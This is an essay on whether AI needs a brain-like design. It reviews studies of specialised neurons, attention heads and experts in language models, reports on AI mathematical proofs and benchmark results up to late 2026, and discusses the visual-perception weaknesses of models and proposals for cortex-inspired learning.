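Meta's code for the network takes about 300 lines, or roughly 10,000 bytes. The weights, at two bytes each, take 16 billion bytes, more than a million times as much. This comparison understates the design a little, because the code calls on large software libraries, much as a genome relies on the cell that reads it, and Meta needed other programs to collect the text and run the training. But even if the whole design took up the 25 million bytes that Kurzweil allowed for the brain's, the weights would be 640 times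 larger. The weights contain what the network learned in training from about 15 trillion tokens of text.

### Specialised units inside a trained model

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity during sentences with its activity during strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same test on 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 words long, and recorded the outputs of every block. A model the size of Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 output units each, or 131,072 units in total. The researchers ranked the units by how much more strongly each responded to sentences than to non-words.

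The researchers then disabled the highest-ranked units in ten of the models. Disabling the top one in 800 units sharply lowered scores on tests of grammar and other language skills, while disabling the same number of random units had very little effect. After losing the top 1 per cent, five models produced gibberish instead of completing "The quick brown fox". After losing a random 1 per cent, four of the five gave the usual ending and one changed the dog to a lamb.

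The same approach worked less well for other abilities. Only three of the ten models had units specifically important for difficult reasoning, and only four had such units for working out what other people believe. The language result also has a possible weakness, because a unit that a model needs to produce any text at all would look like a language unit in these tests.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested whether damage to one ability spares the others. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a near-copy that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. To estimate how much each artificial neuron contributes to getting the answer right, they multiplied the difference in its activity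 between the two versions by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron.

The most important 0.1 per cent of neurons overlapped by 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. The researchers checked that these neurons mattered by replacing their activity with activity from the near-copy and measuring how far accuracy fell.

| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
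|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence of specialisation that nobody designed. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, and it could not solve the reasoning problems. The finer division therefore seems to come with the ability to solve them.

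However, Han and colleagues go too far in describing this as the same modular organisation as the brain's. Even within a domain, two tasks shared few of their most important neurons. Neurons for different domains were also mixed together in the same blocks, whereas the brain groups many of its specialised cells into regions. It does so partly because grouping shortens the wiring, which has no benefit in a transformer. The model's neurons also use the same energy whether or not they are active, so saving energy cannot be the only reason for specialising. The researchers suggest that separate neurons keep different computations, and what the model learns about each, from interfering with one another.

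Results like these depend on how a neuron's importance is measured. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English ones clearly hurt English more in only five. Changing the measure of importance changed which language appeared specialised. The only conclusion that held throughout was that most models have some language-specific structure.

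Attention steps become specialised too. Each one runs as several parallel copies, or heads, which have the same layout but different weights. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings on what some heads do. Induction heads continue a pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, they make "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". Other heads make the model less likely to repeat a word, and retrieval heads fetch facts from earlier in the text.

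Some of these jobs depend on very few heads. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that disabling four or five of a model's 448 heads, about 1 per cent, ruined its ability to find a fact hidden in a long text. Disabling random heads did far less harm. Other abilities are more spread out. According to *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), masking the heads associated with retrieving or recalling facts badly damaged those functions, but calculation and inference suffered less when their own heads were masked.

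The role assigned to a head can also depend on the prompt. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts heads into three roles in logic problems. In one model, 66 heads were classed as splitting up the prompt when its parts came in one order, and 116 when they came in another. A head's role is therefore less fixed than that of a floating-point unit, which does the same job in every program.

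### Experts that share their work

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the single feed-forward network in a block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small network called the router selects a few experts for each token, so the model does much less computation than if it used them all. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with 16 billion weights that uses only 2.8 billion of them for any one token.

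Developers usually give every expert in a block the same layout and leave its job to training. The resulting division of labour is not the split by subject, such as medicine or law, that the name might suggest. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that experts tend to do narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that a single expert does many unrelated things. For each expert in one model, they took the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted them by meaning. The features fell into 11 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert with a single subject and about 17 for random sorting.

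In both accounts, experts do not correspond to broad subjects. Individual neurons correspond to subjects more clearly. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models and identified the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most to each subject, such as medicine, mathematics or code. The sets of neurons identified from two samples of text on the same subject overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples on different subjects. Each subject's neurons were more concentrated in some experts than others, but those experts also served other subjects.

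Zhou and colleagues also found that the neurons' rankings kept changing while the models learned from general text, but barely changed when developers later trained the models to follow instructions. The specialisation therefore comes mainly from learning to predict text, and it does not match the divisions that the engineers designed.

All these studies used models with published weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their strongest models, so it is uncertain how far the same patterns hold there. In the models that researchers can examine, training has produced a great variety of parts from a repeated design running on nearly uniform transistors. The variety that Allen and Greaves saw in the brain can therefore arise in a machine without anyone designing it. The cortical uniformity hypothesis proposes something similar for the neocortex.

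### What the systems could do by late 2026

Allen and Greaves supported premise 3 by pointing out that programs in 2011 were narrow. Language models have made this argument out of date, as the record of the past year shows.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The question is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, and concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

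In the same month, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lean version of that proof and formally verified progress in September on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work than mathematics is. It measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

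More than half of the projects still fail, and an employee who failed that often would soon lose the job. Premise 3 is about human-level intelligence, and no system yet does everything that a capable person does, so nobody has strictly refuted it. But it has much less support now, because developers who had no theory of how the brain proves conjectures or does design work have built systems that can prove famous conjectures and complete some paid design projects. Anyone who still holds the premise has to argue that the remaining abilities depend on the brain in some way that these did not.

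Developers did not need a deep understanding of their own models either. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that knowing all the connections and weights in ChatGPT has not brought any immediate or deep understanding of how it works. The disagreement over what experts do is a small example of this gap. The complexity brake may well apply to the study of language models, but it has not stopped people from building better ones.

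### Mistakes in seeing

The same models still fail at some things that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, grouped in families of four similar questions. Typical tasks were counting the coffee mugs without steam or naming the colours of letters in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to about 86 per cent.

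Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. But 58 per cent of the questions came with an image, and the researchers had chosen questions that some model had already failed. The weakness is still real, and people showed the opposite pattern, doing best on the visual questions and worst on those involving mathematics, logic and language.

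Models showed the same weakness on two other benchmarks. They did consistently poorly on the 2,876 questions about images in *HumanSightBench* (2026), which people can answer easily. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), people scored 96.1 per cent on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, while the best model then available scored 10.6 per cent.

One explanation is that the models lack a part specialised for vision. A large area of the human cortex handles vision, and perhaps a machine needs something equally elaborate. The effect of extra reasoning gives this some support, because more reasoning does not help much if the model has misread the picture. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer before answering, its consistency score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but only 3 on visual ones.

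The differences between models make it less likely that a part is missing. The table shows the percentage of question families in which a model answered every question correctly.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3 | 47.9 |
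| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8 | 30.5 |

Each score could be off by ten points or more because there were only 51 families of visual questions. But the vision score roughly doubled from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra did at least as well on vision as on reasoning and language. Whatever the developers changed, they did so before neuroscientists had explained how the visual cortex works.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when models fail these questions, it is rarely because they lack the ability. Their evidence is that the best models solved something in nearly every family at least once. This is a generous test, since one success in 16 attempts is enough. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded attempts. However, most families with any failure had only one troublesome question, and the models answered closely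 related questions correctly every time, which looks more like unreliable perception than a missing ability.

Models may struggle with the active-vision tasks for a different reason. A person counting regions looks back and forth and keeps track of which ones are done, while a model that converts a picture into numbers only once has to work from whatever detail the conversion kept. If this is the cause, the model lacks a procedure for looking again, which engineers could add in software or through training.

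### The case for a more brain-like design

Some researchers still think that the brain's design matters a great deal. Byrnes, who defends a qualified version of cortical uniformity, argued in his essay *Foom & Doom* (June 2025) that some undiscovered approach, closer to how the cortex learns, would be far more capable than language models and need far less computation to train. His main evidence is that people invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy, whereas language models start with an enormous record of what people have already worked out.

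The difference in learning is large. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by the age of 20, and Llama 3 8B trained on tens of thousands of times as many tokens. People also learn from their other senses and start with what evolution has supplied, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but some gap probably remains. The new proofs weaken a different part of the argument, because nobody had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to copy, although people had posed the question and developed much of the mathematics around it.

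Byrnes's argument gives good reason to think that a better learning algorithm exists, but it does not show that people need to find it before machines reach human level, or that studying the brain is the quickest way to find it. Participants in an online discussion of such arguments disagreed about how long the search would take. One noted that neuroscience is an old field and has not yet found a core algorithm, if there is one. Another replied that a training run using about as much computation as a human lifetime had only recently become cheap, at roughly $200,000, so many more people could now try.

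Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, a company that tries to apply neuroscience to AI, gives a more specific account of what is missing. In the Microsoft Research podcast, he describes the neocortex as some 100,000 columns with essentially the same circuit. In Numenta's theory, each column builds its own model of the world, and the columns reach a shared interpretation through something like a vote. They all work at once and keep learning, while a transformer runs its blocks in order and its weights are fixed once training ends. Doug Burger, the host, gives the example of someone who repairs an uneven step on a staircase, stumbles the first time, hardly notices by the third, and forgets nothing else.

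Learning of this kind would be useful in almost any job, and it is close to the property that Kokotajlo thought a good argument from design would need. A language model can partly make up for lacking it by keeping notes, but it has to reread them each time. Whether that is enough is an open question that later scores on long projects will help to answer. Byrnes and Ahmad both think that much of the cortex repeats a design, and that engineers have not yet found the right one to repeat. Neither bases the case on the variety of neurons.

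Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, is closer to the original contrast with transistors. Kirkpatrick argues that neurons do more complex things than transistors, that mathematicians prove theorems outside the logic of artificial computers, and that devices would therefore need a new kind of computing to replicate us. The claim about neurons is correct, but a program can use thousands of transistors to do the work of one neuron.

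The argument about theorems is also less damaging than it sounds. Some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic, but mathematicians prove them by adopting stronger axioms, which a computer can use too. Kirkpatrick may still be right that replicating a person would take a different kind of machine, but AI forecasts are usually about what machines can do, and a machine can do a person's work without being a replica.

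An essay in The Transmitter argues the opposite, that AI has succeeded by moving away from the brain and will probably continue to do so. Neuroscience contributed several useful ideas to earlier networks, including reinforcement learning and convolution, which came from studies of the visual cortex. Attention in transformers, however, has little in common with what neuroscientists mean by the word. It multiplies two sets of activity, which is easy for a digital computer but awkward for neurons. A transformer also has no internal sense of time, so ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before answering unless it runs a separate program. This example supports the essay's argument, because an ordinary clock can provide the timing without copying how the brain keeps time.

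The essay concedes that transformers use a great deal of energy and that researchers are returning to networks that carry information forward from one step to the next, as brains do, though it adds that these newer networks are not very realistic models of the brain either. The history since 2017 supports the essay's main claim that there is more than one way to build intelligence. That history is weaker evidence that researchers have nothing left to learn from the brain, because developers have put far more money into transformers than into the alternatives.

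The Transmitter is more doubtful about consciousness. It asks whether a conscious program would spend a year in a single frozen experience if its computer ran at one step a year, and suggests that most theories of consciousness would rule out sentience in an AI running on a conventional digital computer. What such an AI can do is a separate question, since a slower computer would take longer to produce a proof but the proof would be just as correct.
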